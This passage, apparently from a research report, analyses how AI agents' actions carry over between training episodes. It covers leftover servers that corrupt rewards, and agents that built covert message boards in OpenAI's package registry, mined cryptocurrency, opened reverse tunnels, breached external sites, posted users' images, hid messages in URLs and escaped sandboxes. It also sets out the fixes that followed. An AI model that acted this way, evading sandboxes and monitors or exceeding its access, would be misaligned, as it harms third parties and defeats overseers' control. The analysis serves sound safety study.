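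DeepSeek used to keep the program that ran the agent on the same interruptible machines as the model, so an interruption destroyed the program but not the sandbox. To recover, the system reused the result of each completed command from a log instead of running the command again. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program has run in a container away from the GPUs, and a restarted training job reconnects to it.

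Neither approach can undo effects outside the sandbox. If an agent uploads a file to a remote service just before a crash, Belayer can restore the sandbox to a state from before the upload, but the file stays on the service and the agent may upload it again. Belayer's guarantee also does not cover folders mounted from the host or background programs on the host.

### A leftover server that passes the test

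A surviving process can corrupt a reward. Suppose the calendar program from the earlier example runs as a server on port 8000, and the operators reuse the container and grade the work inside it.

1. In episode 1, the agent fixes the date function, starts the server and passes the check.
2. The reset restores the original, faulty files but doesn't stop the server.
3. In episode 2, the agent edits the date function incorrectly.
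4. The check tries to start a server with the new code. The old server still has port 8000, so the new one exits with an error, which the check ignores.
5. The check requests a date from port 8000. The old server returns the right answer, and episode 2 passes.

If the agent in episode 1 had got the fix wrong, its server would instead cause a correct solution in episode 2 to fail. The first server keeps the port until something stops it, so one early attempt could determine the result of every later attempt in that container. If every attempt has the same chance of being right, false passes and false failures are equally likely.

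#### If it happens once

Suppose episode 2 was one of eight attempts at a hard task, and the other seven failed in clean containers. With a plain group baseline, the false pass gets an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The update makes the incorrect edit more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that attempt. Without the false pass, all eight attempts would have scored zero and the group would have had no effect on the weights. A false pass does the most damage on tasks the model can't yet solve, because it may be the only pass in the group. Even so, one bad update among thousands is unlikely to matter much.

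#### If it happens regularly

Now suppose that an old server answers the check in a share q of attempts, regardless of what the agent does, and gives the right answer with probability s. An agent whose own solution is correct with probability c has an expected reward of

(1 − q)·c + q·s.

The second term is an inherited bonus, which cancels on average under the basic policy-gradient update. Because of the first term, correct work still increases reward, but by less. With q = 0.6, a correct solution earns 0.4 more than an incorrect one, instead of 1. If the reward also included a penalty of 0.5 for the extra time that a proper fix takes, training would teach the agent not to attempt one.

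The effect is worse if the agent can influence which server answers. A careful programmer stops whatever is using port 8000 before starting a new server. If the agent's own solutions are right 30% of the time and the old servers are right 80% of the time, stopping the old server lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.3. Training would then discourage this good habit and might encourage the agent to look for running servers to leave in place. If engineers later fixed the check, the policy might still need many more updates to unlearn this behavior.

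None of this gives the agent in episode 1 a reason to leave its server running for the next agent, since its reward is already final. But shutting the server down takes an extra action and earns nothing, so leftover servers can become common even without any reward from later episodes.

The check could avoid these errors by choosing an unused port and confirming that the process answering its request is the one it just started.

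### Forgotten, useful or hard to kill

A process may keep running because the agent forgot it, because a later step needs it, or because the agent tried to stop anyone from ending it. To support the last explanation, an investigator would need evidence beyond the process's age, such as a script that restarts the process after someone kills it, or reasoning in which the agent plans to survive a shutdown.

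#### Endless output and stuck searches

At DeepSeek, the saved output of the command `yes` grew to tens of gigabytes. The command prints the same line until something stops it, and people use it to answer a program's repeated requests for confirmation. Huang and colleagues list the case among failures that came from ordinary commands and mistakes, without any deliberate attempt to do damage. They do not report that the process outlived its episode, so the case is good evidence of an accident but doesn't show that the agent wanted the process to last.

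OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem that arose in a test, not during training. To try out a new monitoring system, the company replayed some internal tasks in which a model had previously taken unwanted actions. In one replay, the model had started many file searches that got stuck, and every new shell command hung. The searches had persisted by accident, and the model tried to clear them by issuing a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in that environment. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity, though the command could have ended useful work along with the searches.

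#### The mining in the ROME report

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on a coding agent called ROME, describes a more serious case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected attempts to reach internal systems from the team's training servers, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent itself had used GPUs for mining and, in one case, had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets someone outside get back in. The agent had not been instructed to do any of this and did not need to for its tasks.

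The report does not establish that any of these processes survived its episode. It gives no start or end times for the miner or the tunnel. The alerts matched particular episodes, which suggests that the activity took place while agents were working, and agents in different runs could each have started it afresh. A miner that outlived its episode should have produced traffic that matched no current activity by the agent, although this would be hard to spot on servers that run many episodes at once. The training team's sandbox software can reset an existing environment or save a sandbox as a new image, so a process could in principle have survived, but the report does not connect the mining to either feature.

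Starting a miner takes specific commands, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for why the mining began. The tasks did not need mining, so it was not useful persistence either. The tunnel could bypass a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but that is different from resisting termination. The report describes no attempt to hide a process from a reset or restart it afterwards. The evidence therefore supports unauthorised use of computing power for an unknown length of time.

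Training's role is also unclear. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section about preparing training data, some of which the team collected by running other models. The report doesn't give scores for the episodes with mining, so it can't show that training reinforced the behaviour.

#### Attempts to act after a session or run

There is better evidence of agents deliberately trying to affect what happened after a session or run ended. DeepSeek's agents tried to overwrite the shell program, partly to insert commands into later shell sessions. Killing the old session's processes would not have prevented this, because the next session would have run the altered program. However, the agents were looking for answers to their tasks, and the later sessions were in the same sandbox.

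METR (2026) reports that during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, some agents tried to set up "trip-wires" that would extract information about the scoring program after an agent had submitted its work. This is evidence that they planned beyond the submission, but not that they tried to keep a process alive through a reset. METR also found that the agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face wound down after many of their runs ended, which suggests that much of it depended on agents that were still running.

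The agents started some processes that could run without them. They had placed a control script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. One agent complained that another's workers there were still running despite requests to pause. OpenAI's responders also had to shut down six groups of containers that the models had created within OpenAI's own systems. Deleting the original sandboxes would not have stopped these processes, which were deliberate and useful to the agents.

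## Case report: notes left between runs in OpenAI's package registry

A note can outlast the agent that wrote it, even with no process left running, if it is stored where other agents can reach it. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes for one another in Artifactory, the package registry. Some did so during reinforcement-learning training, in runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

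OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, examines what the agents did in July. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so almost everything known about the training runs comes from OpenAI.

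### One registry behind many sandboxes

In most training and evaluation tasks, OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. For some tasks, it enabled an official collaboration tool that let an agent delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them.

Agents often need to install software, but OpenAI did not want their containers to contact public package sites directly, so it hosted its own package registry, a copy of Artifactory. OpenAI explains that the shared credentials let agents write notes to the registry without exploiting any vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues add that the registry did not hide users' activity from one another, so agents could see that others were fetching packages.

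### From a stray file to a message board

The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from April 20, but OpenAI does not explain why the agent wrote it. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed but accidentally left a file in the registry.

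On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file but could not get it. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent seems to have thought success unlikely. OpenAI quotes its reasoning in a summary published with the report, where the agent considers asking whether anyone has found the file and adds "but likely no".

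From May 13, other agents probing the registry found notes like this one and began to reply and post requests of their own. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the registry, partly by using information that other runs had left on this improvised message board. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board around that time, but agents went on using it for more than five weeks.

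It matters whether these were training runs, because only training changes a model's weights. OpenAI describes the runs of May 8 and May 12 as training in its main text, but says in its table of events that the missing file belonged to an evaluation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Willison at first wondered whether the speakers meant an evaluation, but concluded that they meant training because they also mentioned a reward signal.

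### A model trained while the board existed

According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11 that could use Artifactory and benefit from messages earlier models had left. It was very probably the unreleased research model behind most of the events in July, since OpenAI confirms that it trained that model while the board existed.

For this model, the notes from May were policy-independent leftovers, and any notes its own earlier versions wrote were policy-shaped. OpenAI found unauthorised communication in a training run that contributed to the model, so the model may well have been exposed to both kinds. OpenAI has not published how many there were of each.

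On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator rights over the registry. Over the following days, they used the board to share commands, results and credentials. An alert on June 27 led OpenAI's responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the registry and made it unavailable.

### The clean-up and the new board

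OpenAI took the registry offline on July 5. That day and the next, engineers removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes that agents had exploited, limited the requests that agents could make, and brought a rebuilt registry online. It contained none of the old messages. OpenAI acknowledges that clearing them was a side effect of the repair, because the leaders of the response did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance.

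Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. By the end of the next day, they had a new board. Wijk and colleagues traced it to an agent with an impossible task, which had found that it could create folders in the registry and experimented with them. About seven hours later, after seeing that many other agents were using the same registry, it realised that a folder's name could carry a message. It used one to ask for ideas, which did not require the credentials that OpenAI had just withdrawn.

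The two accounts date the new board differently. OpenAI records the first write at 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The gap matches the founder's seven hours of experiments, so OpenAI's time probably marks a test folder that was not yet meant as a message. Wijk and colleagues also found that another board elsewhere in the registry was about five hours old by then. The founder of the main board did not know about it.

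Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the evaluation.

Material in the registry outlasted many of the runs that produced it. Some time after July 13, according to Wijk and colleagues, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had devised. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model recovered keys and code that earlier agents had left in the registry, and OpenAI reports that they used these to regain administrator access. The keys and code carried over from one model to another through the registry rather than through learning.

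### Who gained from a note

As with the caches discussed earlier, ordinary training could reinforce a note only for what its author gained before its own run ended. The agents' actions differed a great deal in this respect:

| What the agent did | What it could gain in its own run | What other agents could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left a file by accident | Nothing from the file | A hint that the registry accepted files |
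| Asked for a missing file | The file, if somebody replied in time | A sign that other agents were present |
| Read the board for methods or answers | A higher score | Nothing |
| Answered somebody else's request | Perhaps a favour in return | The answer |
| Passed on its notes near the end of its run | Little or nothing | A head start |

The May 12 request is easy to explain because the agent wanted help with its own task. If the file had arrived in time and the agent had then succeeded, training would have reinforced asking. OpenAI does not report that anybody supplied the file, but training would hardly have discouraged a failed request either. An agent that cannot do its task loses almost nothing by leaving a note, and with a group baseline, a group in which every attempt fails causes no update. On impossible tasks, a habit of asking for help can survive many failures, and a single success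 can strongly reinforce it.

Answering is harder to explain, because it takes effort and benefits another agent. One possible motive is trade. OpenAI gives a hypothetical message, which it calls highly representative of what it saw in training, in which an agent answers one question and asks for the answer to another. In July, however, Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades. Agents usually shared what they knew without any clear benefit to their own task. Between July 7 and July 13, agents shared information or ideas in 37,386 messages and asked for something in 19,261. These counts are only a rough measure of generosity, because the larger category also includes greetings and acknowledgements.

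Agents also helped runs that would continue after their own. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder heard from a new agent that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent its notes so that the new agent could take over the research. Because the two runs overlapped, the founder could still benefit in return, and it later tried a technique that the new agent's project had produced. Other agents could expect nothing in return, including some that set the trip-wires mentioned earlier, which would report only after their own runs had ended. One of them reasoned that the results would be "not useful to us, but shared pool", and went ahead.

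Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt. They often had little to lose, because the organisers looked for agents that had little budget left or already expected to fail. Agents did consider the risk to their own results. The agent that first proposed the trip-wires deleted its own trip-wire shortly before submitting, after estimating that it was more likely to spoil the agent's result than improve it.

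None of this improved any agent's score. The agents had worked out early on how to calculate the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. These runs were also evaluations, which measure a model without training it, so rewards in July cannot explain why the agents helped one another. The cause must be either how OpenAI had trained the models earlier or how they responded to the situation.

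### What training reinforced

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned to collaborate through the official tool, began collaborating through improvised channels too, and were then reinforced for doing so. To check how common the behaviour was, OpenAI used automated monitors to review the agents' reasoning in past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

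One would expect this if useful exchanges raised scores and idle ones did not. But the model was also becoming more capable during the run, and notes may have been accumulating in the shared services. An agent that looked late in training could have found more worth copying than one that looked early, even if the weights had never changed. OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving an early and a late version of the model the same saved copy of the registry.

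OpenAI states that training reinforced communication through the notes, but it gives no example of a note that earned a reward for the agent that wrote or read it. It does give a full example of another kind of cheating, in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library gained access to the hidden original and copied it. The agent received a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. For the notes, OpenAI also does not distinguish writing from reading. Reading seems more likely to have been reinforced, because a reader can use what it finds immediately, whereas a writer has to wait for a reply.

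### A learned habit or a fresh idea

OpenAI says the agents behind the July 8 board had trained while the earlier board existed. It thinks that what they learned in training "likely" made the idea of using the registry this way more obvious to them. Willison (2026) puts more weight on training and, in a comment on the timeline, suspects it is the key to what went wrong.

Alternatively, any capable model might have had the same idea in the same position. The agent of May 12 apparently thought of asking for help before there was any board to copy. In July, the founder of the main board arrived at the idea gradually and used folder names where the earlier agents had mostly used files. The agents that came across the new board also seemed surprised, and one reacted with "OH MY GOD!"

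That surprise is poor evidence against a learned habit, though, because training changes how a model tends to behave but doesn't normally leave a memory of particular episodes. A model that had learned to look for other agents could still show surprise when it found them.

The speed of the rebuilding is also weaker evidence of a learned habit than it first appears. The main board began about 26 hours after the first agents in Wijk and colleagues' sample started work, whereas the first note asking for help came more than three weeks after the first known file. But many thousands of agents were running in July, and only one had to think of starting a board. Suppose that 20,000 agents ran and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one. The probability that at least one would do so is 86%. If training had made every agent ten times as likely to start one, the probability would be almost 100%.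 These figures are invented, but they show that a new board could have been likely with or without a learned habit. If it was, its appearance is little evidence either way.

The number of agents that joined might be more informative if there were something to compare it with. OpenAI had no model trained in the same way but without a board to find. Its released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the research model for nearly all the rest. This does not show that Sol was less inclined to join, because neither account gives the number of agents that each model ran. Sol's training may also have included improvised channels, since OpenAI found them in the training of several models. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly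 done something similar.

Training may also have taught the models a more general habit of probing shared systems whenever they got stuck. OpenAI found that probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that agents received positive rewards when it helped them complete a task. The accidental file of May 8 and the test folders of July 8 both came from probing. A model that probes more will find more places to write and more of what others have written, even if training never rewarded messages. This explanation fits the published evidence at least as well as the idea that the models learned a specific habit of building message boards, and it needs fewer assumptions.

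Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same impossible tasks to three models: a version from before the model was exposed to the board, a version from after, and a third model trained identically but with no shared place to write. Each agent would have its own empty registry, and the researchers would count how many agents probed it and how many left a message for others. Outside researchers can't run this test because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model's weights.

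### Two readings of the July board

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They received 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that produced each one. The search found the action for 93 of them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their sample produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board.

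The sample therefore covers this board almost completely, but it isn't evidence of how common the behaviour was among agents in general, because OpenAI selected the transcripts for involvement in these events. Almost all of it dates from after the clean-up, the exception being a transcript from June 26 in which an agent discovers that others with different tasks have made a bulletin board and are trying to help one another. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and had taken part in the events. The quoted reasoning is good evidence of what particular agents considered, but the classifications of hundreds of transcripts are less certain.

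OpenAI emphasises what agents stood to gain from the board, which let them keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool the computing power of separate runs. Wijk and colleagues pay more attention to agents that helped without gaining anything, and did not notice any that used others' work while contributing only to their own task. Both accounts can be true, because a board that some agents maintain unselfishly is useful to every agent that reads it, but they suggest different causes. A learning algorithm can directly reinforce an agent for using information that raises its own score. Help that doesn't benefit the helper needs another explanation, and training with the official collaboration tool is a plausible one.

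Accounts also differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or obtain the scoring program, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's summary also describes agents reasoning at length about the scorer, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

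Both accounts agree that impossible or very difficult tasks led agents to use the board. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer.

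### The fixes

The repair of July 5 and 6 removed the notes, the shared credentials and the known weaknesses, but agents from many sandboxes could still create folders in the registry. OpenAI went further after discovering its agents' part in the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, starting on July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, and then removed Artifactory from that environment. They also required every run there to use a small virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training of the research model and models derived from it.

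For the longer term, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk sandboxes can still reach. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false.

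OpenAI also has new graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should weaken the incentive to ask strangers for help, because an agent with an impossible task will have another way to earn reward. OpenAI is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may protect agents that read a board, but an agent that refuses every instruction it finds could still leave its own notes.

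These measures did not immediately block every route between tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI found in deliberate tests that tasks it had isolated from one another could still exchange information.

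## Lasting effects of training runs on live external services

OpenAI could wipe the message board in its package registry because it owned the registry. When an agent writes to somebody else's website, the company training the agent has no backup to restore and may not know that the site has changed.

### Why a reset stops at the sandbox

A reset returns the sandbox to its starting state but does not undo an episode's effects outside it. Operators can restore the sandbox because they keep a copy of that starting state. To reverse effects outside the sandbox, they can only take further actions, such as asking a hosting company to delete a file, and those may come too late.

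A sent message stays in the recipient's mailbox, and the recipient may already have read it. A new account stays open, and deleting the sandbox may destroy the only copy of the account's password, so the operators can no longer log in to close it. An uploaded file may also exist in the host's backups, and search engines or archives may have copied a posted link.

Training multiplies these effects because agents attempt the same task many times. Eight attempts at one restaurant-booking task, for example, would book eight tables where a person would book one. The travel-planning agents described earlier made five passes through about 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of about 40,000 attempts. If agents did that much training on live services and one attempt in a thousand uploaded a file, they would leave about 40 files behind. If uploading also raised the score,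 training would make it more common. Even a cap of ten requests per attempt would allow about 400,000 requests over the whole run.

OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times (Hale, 2026). Over three months, that would average about 180 scans a day. The site's owners would have to deal with the combined load, even though they might never notice one scan on its own.

### The return-path test

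An episode's effect on an external service can influence a later episode only if it lasts until then, the later agent can reach it, and it changes that agent's observations or score. If any of these conditions fails, the effect may still harm other people, but training can't reward an agent for what the effect does in later episodes.

A return path alone does not create such a reward, because under ordinary training an agent that leaves something behind gets no credit for a later agent's gain. But it makes leftovers worth searching for, and it could matter more if the return being optimized covers several episodes or if a slower process selects among policies.

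### Files on an Australian Medicare server

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, including writing files to the server.

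OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the activity occurred during "internal training and evaluation" but does not specify which of the two produced the Medicare case, so it is unclear whether training could have reinforced the behaviour.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place on June 19. OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had documented the access by August 12. On September 10 the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, twelve weeks after the access, then confirmed the weakness and fixed it themselves. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled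 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

In the email, OpenAI wrote that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back. An agent in a later attempt could have found this file if it was still there and the agent gained the same access. The file would probably have been of little use, although, like the accidental file in OpenAI's registry, it could have shown that agent that writing was possible.

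OpenAI's email of September 10 reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of September 28 lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A working password could help a later agent much more than a test file could, but it would have to be stored outside the sandbox to survive the reset. Neither account describes the model doing this, so the published evidence supports a possible path to a later agent through the test file but not through the credentials.

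### Users' images on public hosts

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, so it is again unclear whether each case occurred during training or testing. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that 53 might be the number of images or of users, each of whom could have uploaded several.

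The hosting companies helped OpenAI remove most of the images, but some were still online when OpenAI disclosed the incident. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't identify the affected users or warn them directly. This is presumably because OpenAI had earlier passed the images through a filter meant to break the link to their owners.

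The agents may have needed a public address for an image so that an outside service could examine it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes agents uploading a task image or other data for image searches or citations on two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026. It isn't clear whether these uploads are among the 53.

The users bore the harm, and the surviving copies gave later episodes little or nothing. A later agent was unlikely to reach the copies because the links were unlisted, so it would need to find the address written down somewhere. Even then, an agent attempting the same task would already have the image.

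### Messages in links and on a wiki

Agents can also leave information behind through the web addresses they request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explains that requesting a page sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If the address contains encoded text, that text stays in the log, even if the agent only asked to read a page. Normally only the site's owner can see the log, but some services publish the addresses that people submit, and a later agent could find the text there.

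Antipov (2026), in an article published by the security company Zenity, reports that the company found about a thousand more messages that OpenAI's agents had hidden in web addresses. According to the article, the agents had turned ordinary web services into external memory. Memory is useful only if it is read back, so agents are more likely to have read these messages back than the images. It is unclear whether these agents were in training or evaluation, and whether they usually read their own messages or those of other agents.

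Other records have certainly lasted long enough for outsiders to find. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Transluce, examines agents' requests in a public website scanner and a Portuguese web archive. The agents had fetched data from other sites by using the archive's feature for saving pages on request. An archive is designed to keep what it receives, so a later agent could have found the same records as the researchers. In these datasets, the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

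The clearest case of stored information returning to agents involves a small German wiki maintained by volunteers. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on the wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their tasks involved several rounds of looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to save and share answers, and tried to predict which questions they would get in future. If one agent had already posted the answer to a question, another agent that later received the question could copy it.

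Some agents set up heartbeats, signals that repeat until the sender stops, to learn when they would be terminated. A terminated agent can't see when its own heartbeat stopped, so the information could help only agents that were still running or started later. Heartbeats are therefore better evidence that agents were writing for others than saved answers would be, since an agent might save an answer for its own next round.

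The site's owner had to do the cleanup, and the agents noticed that messages were disappearing. The investigators believe OpenAI discovered the board before they published their findings on September 4. They attribute the board to a different group of agents from the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

If these were training runs, training would have reinforced reading the wiki more readily than posting on it, as with the registry notes. The posts show who could have benefited, but not how the runs were scored.

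### Purchases, uploads and graders

OpenAI has also disclosed several smaller cases. Fried and Sabin's article covers some of them, as does Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes others, including a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026) reports that agents reposted data from the SEC, the US financial regulator.

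| What the agents did | Likely gain in their own episode | How a later episode could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a file in order to cite it | The answer had the citation that the task required | A web search might find the file, and the agent might mistake it for an independent source |
| Put a workbook on public hosts for collaborating agents | The others could open it | An agent with the address could still download it |
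| Paid from a stranger's wallet | The task could continue | The wallet would hold less money |
| Reposted SEC data | Possibly easier access to the data | An agent might find the copy |

The last column lists possibilities; nobody has reported a later episode that encountered one of these effects. In the wallet example, the return path would make later attempts harder, because money spent by one agent is no longer available to the next. The wallet payment happened during testing on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

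In most of these cases, the gain within the episode is enough to explain the action without supposing that the agents were preparing for later runs. Training could still reinforce such actions if the grader rewarded the result. In one case, a "highly persistent" internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. According to Forlini, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the conduct. A grader that checks only the final figure would not penalize an agent for what it did to an external server.

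There is less evidence from other companies. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations' websites, but it is unclear from the testimony whether they left anything there. There seems to be no public report of training runs at Meta or Moonshot making lasting changes to outside systems. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such changes occurred, because OpenAI found most of its 19 published cases months after they happened, often by searching old records.

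### Substitutes and their costs

The surest way to prevent lasting effects is to keep agents away from live services during training. Engineers can do this by replacing the services, or they can let agents use the real ones and try to limit what the agents do to them.

With a recorded web, agents read saved pages, so nothing they do reaches the original sites. Agents can also see the same pages on every attempt at a task, which makes the group comparison fairer. But the Medicare task would become impossible if no saved page contained the figure it required, and impossible tasks led many agents to OpenAI's registry. A team that moves its tasks offline therefore needs to check that each one can still be answered from the saved copy. It also needs to keep that copy fixed, because if the software added new pages whenever an agent requested them, earlier agents' requests would affect what later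 agents found.

Simulated websites let agents do more, such as filling in forms or buying things, and engineers can reset these sites like any other part of the sandbox. However, the sites take more work to build, and an agent may learn habits that work only in the simulation.

Test accounts let agents practise on the real service without using a customer's account. However, the messages agents send from them are still real, and somebody has to clean up the accounts between episodes. Agents can also use test accounts that were never meant for them. The title of OpenAI's report on the cryptocurrency payment calls the stranger's wallet a funded test wallet.

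Limits on writing block ordinary uploads and posts but still let agents read pages. However, a request to read a page can itself leave text behind, as the link messages show. According to the investigation of the German wiki, agents wrote to the internet through ordinary page requests. Allowing only approved addresses would be stricter, but it would also block many harmless pages.

Logs can make some effects reversible if engineers plan for it. Before an upload goes out, the software could record the destination and whatever is needed to delete the file later. For a new account, it could save the password outside the sandbox. These records wouldn't help with a message that somebody has read or a payment that the recipient won't return.

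Reconstructing events afterwards is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 GPUs. At that rate, two months would cost over $30 million. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations, each of which may have had to investigate its own systems. Regulators also want earlier notice of incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its security team had documented the breach.

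### The move to an offline web

OpenAI announced on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had moved its frontier training and evaluation to offline environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a cached copy of the web during training. The change followed a September 20 incident in which a model in training got online through a badly configured server. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has better safeguards. Full isolation is not yet possible because staff still need some outside connections to run and monitor tests.

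OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from the small virtual machines that served as sandboxes. Others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of the open-source software involved and began monitoring for such signals. It found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

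The offline web removes return paths through wikis and image hosts as long as the barrier holds, but not those through OpenAI's internal services, which need their own controls. The timing signals are less of a concern for carry-over between episodes because, unlike files, they disappear when the sender stops. They can reach a later episode only if another agent receives and stores them.

Anthropic made a narrower change on October 9, cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Constantin. Evaluations don't train the model, so the change mainly protects outsiders from the effects of the tests. It also prevents one tested model from leaving answers on the web that the next could find.

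### What the models no longer practise

A saved copy of the web starts going out of date immediately, and it reproduces only some of the ways live sites respond. Live sites change their layout, require a login, slow down or refuse a request. Models trained offline get less practice with all of this, including the kind of refusal that several of OpenAI's agents tried to get around. Designers who want a model to learn to stop when a site blocks it now have to build blocking into the training sites.

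Evaluations may also become less informative. A model might notice that the news stops on a certain date, conclude that it is being tested, and behave differently. A test in which no request can reach a real server gives less direct evidence of what the model would do to one.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a measurement of these losses. Researchers could fairly easily measure how much saved copies of web pages distort a test. They could give a finished model the same reading tasks on live pages and on copies saved that day, with people approving every request to a live site, and compare its success rates. Measuring how offline training affects a model's skill would require training two otherwise identical models, one offline and one on the live web, which would bring back the risk that the offline web was meant to remove.

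## Whether rewarded carry-over teaches models to acquire and protect resources

Offline training limits what future models can practise, but a model keeps the habits its earlier training rewarded. If an agent scored higher because it found an old password or kept a server running, the updates may have taught it something specific, such as where to look, or something broad, such as a preference for more access. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how the model will behave in settings unlike its training.

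### Narrow habits, general gathering or score-seeking

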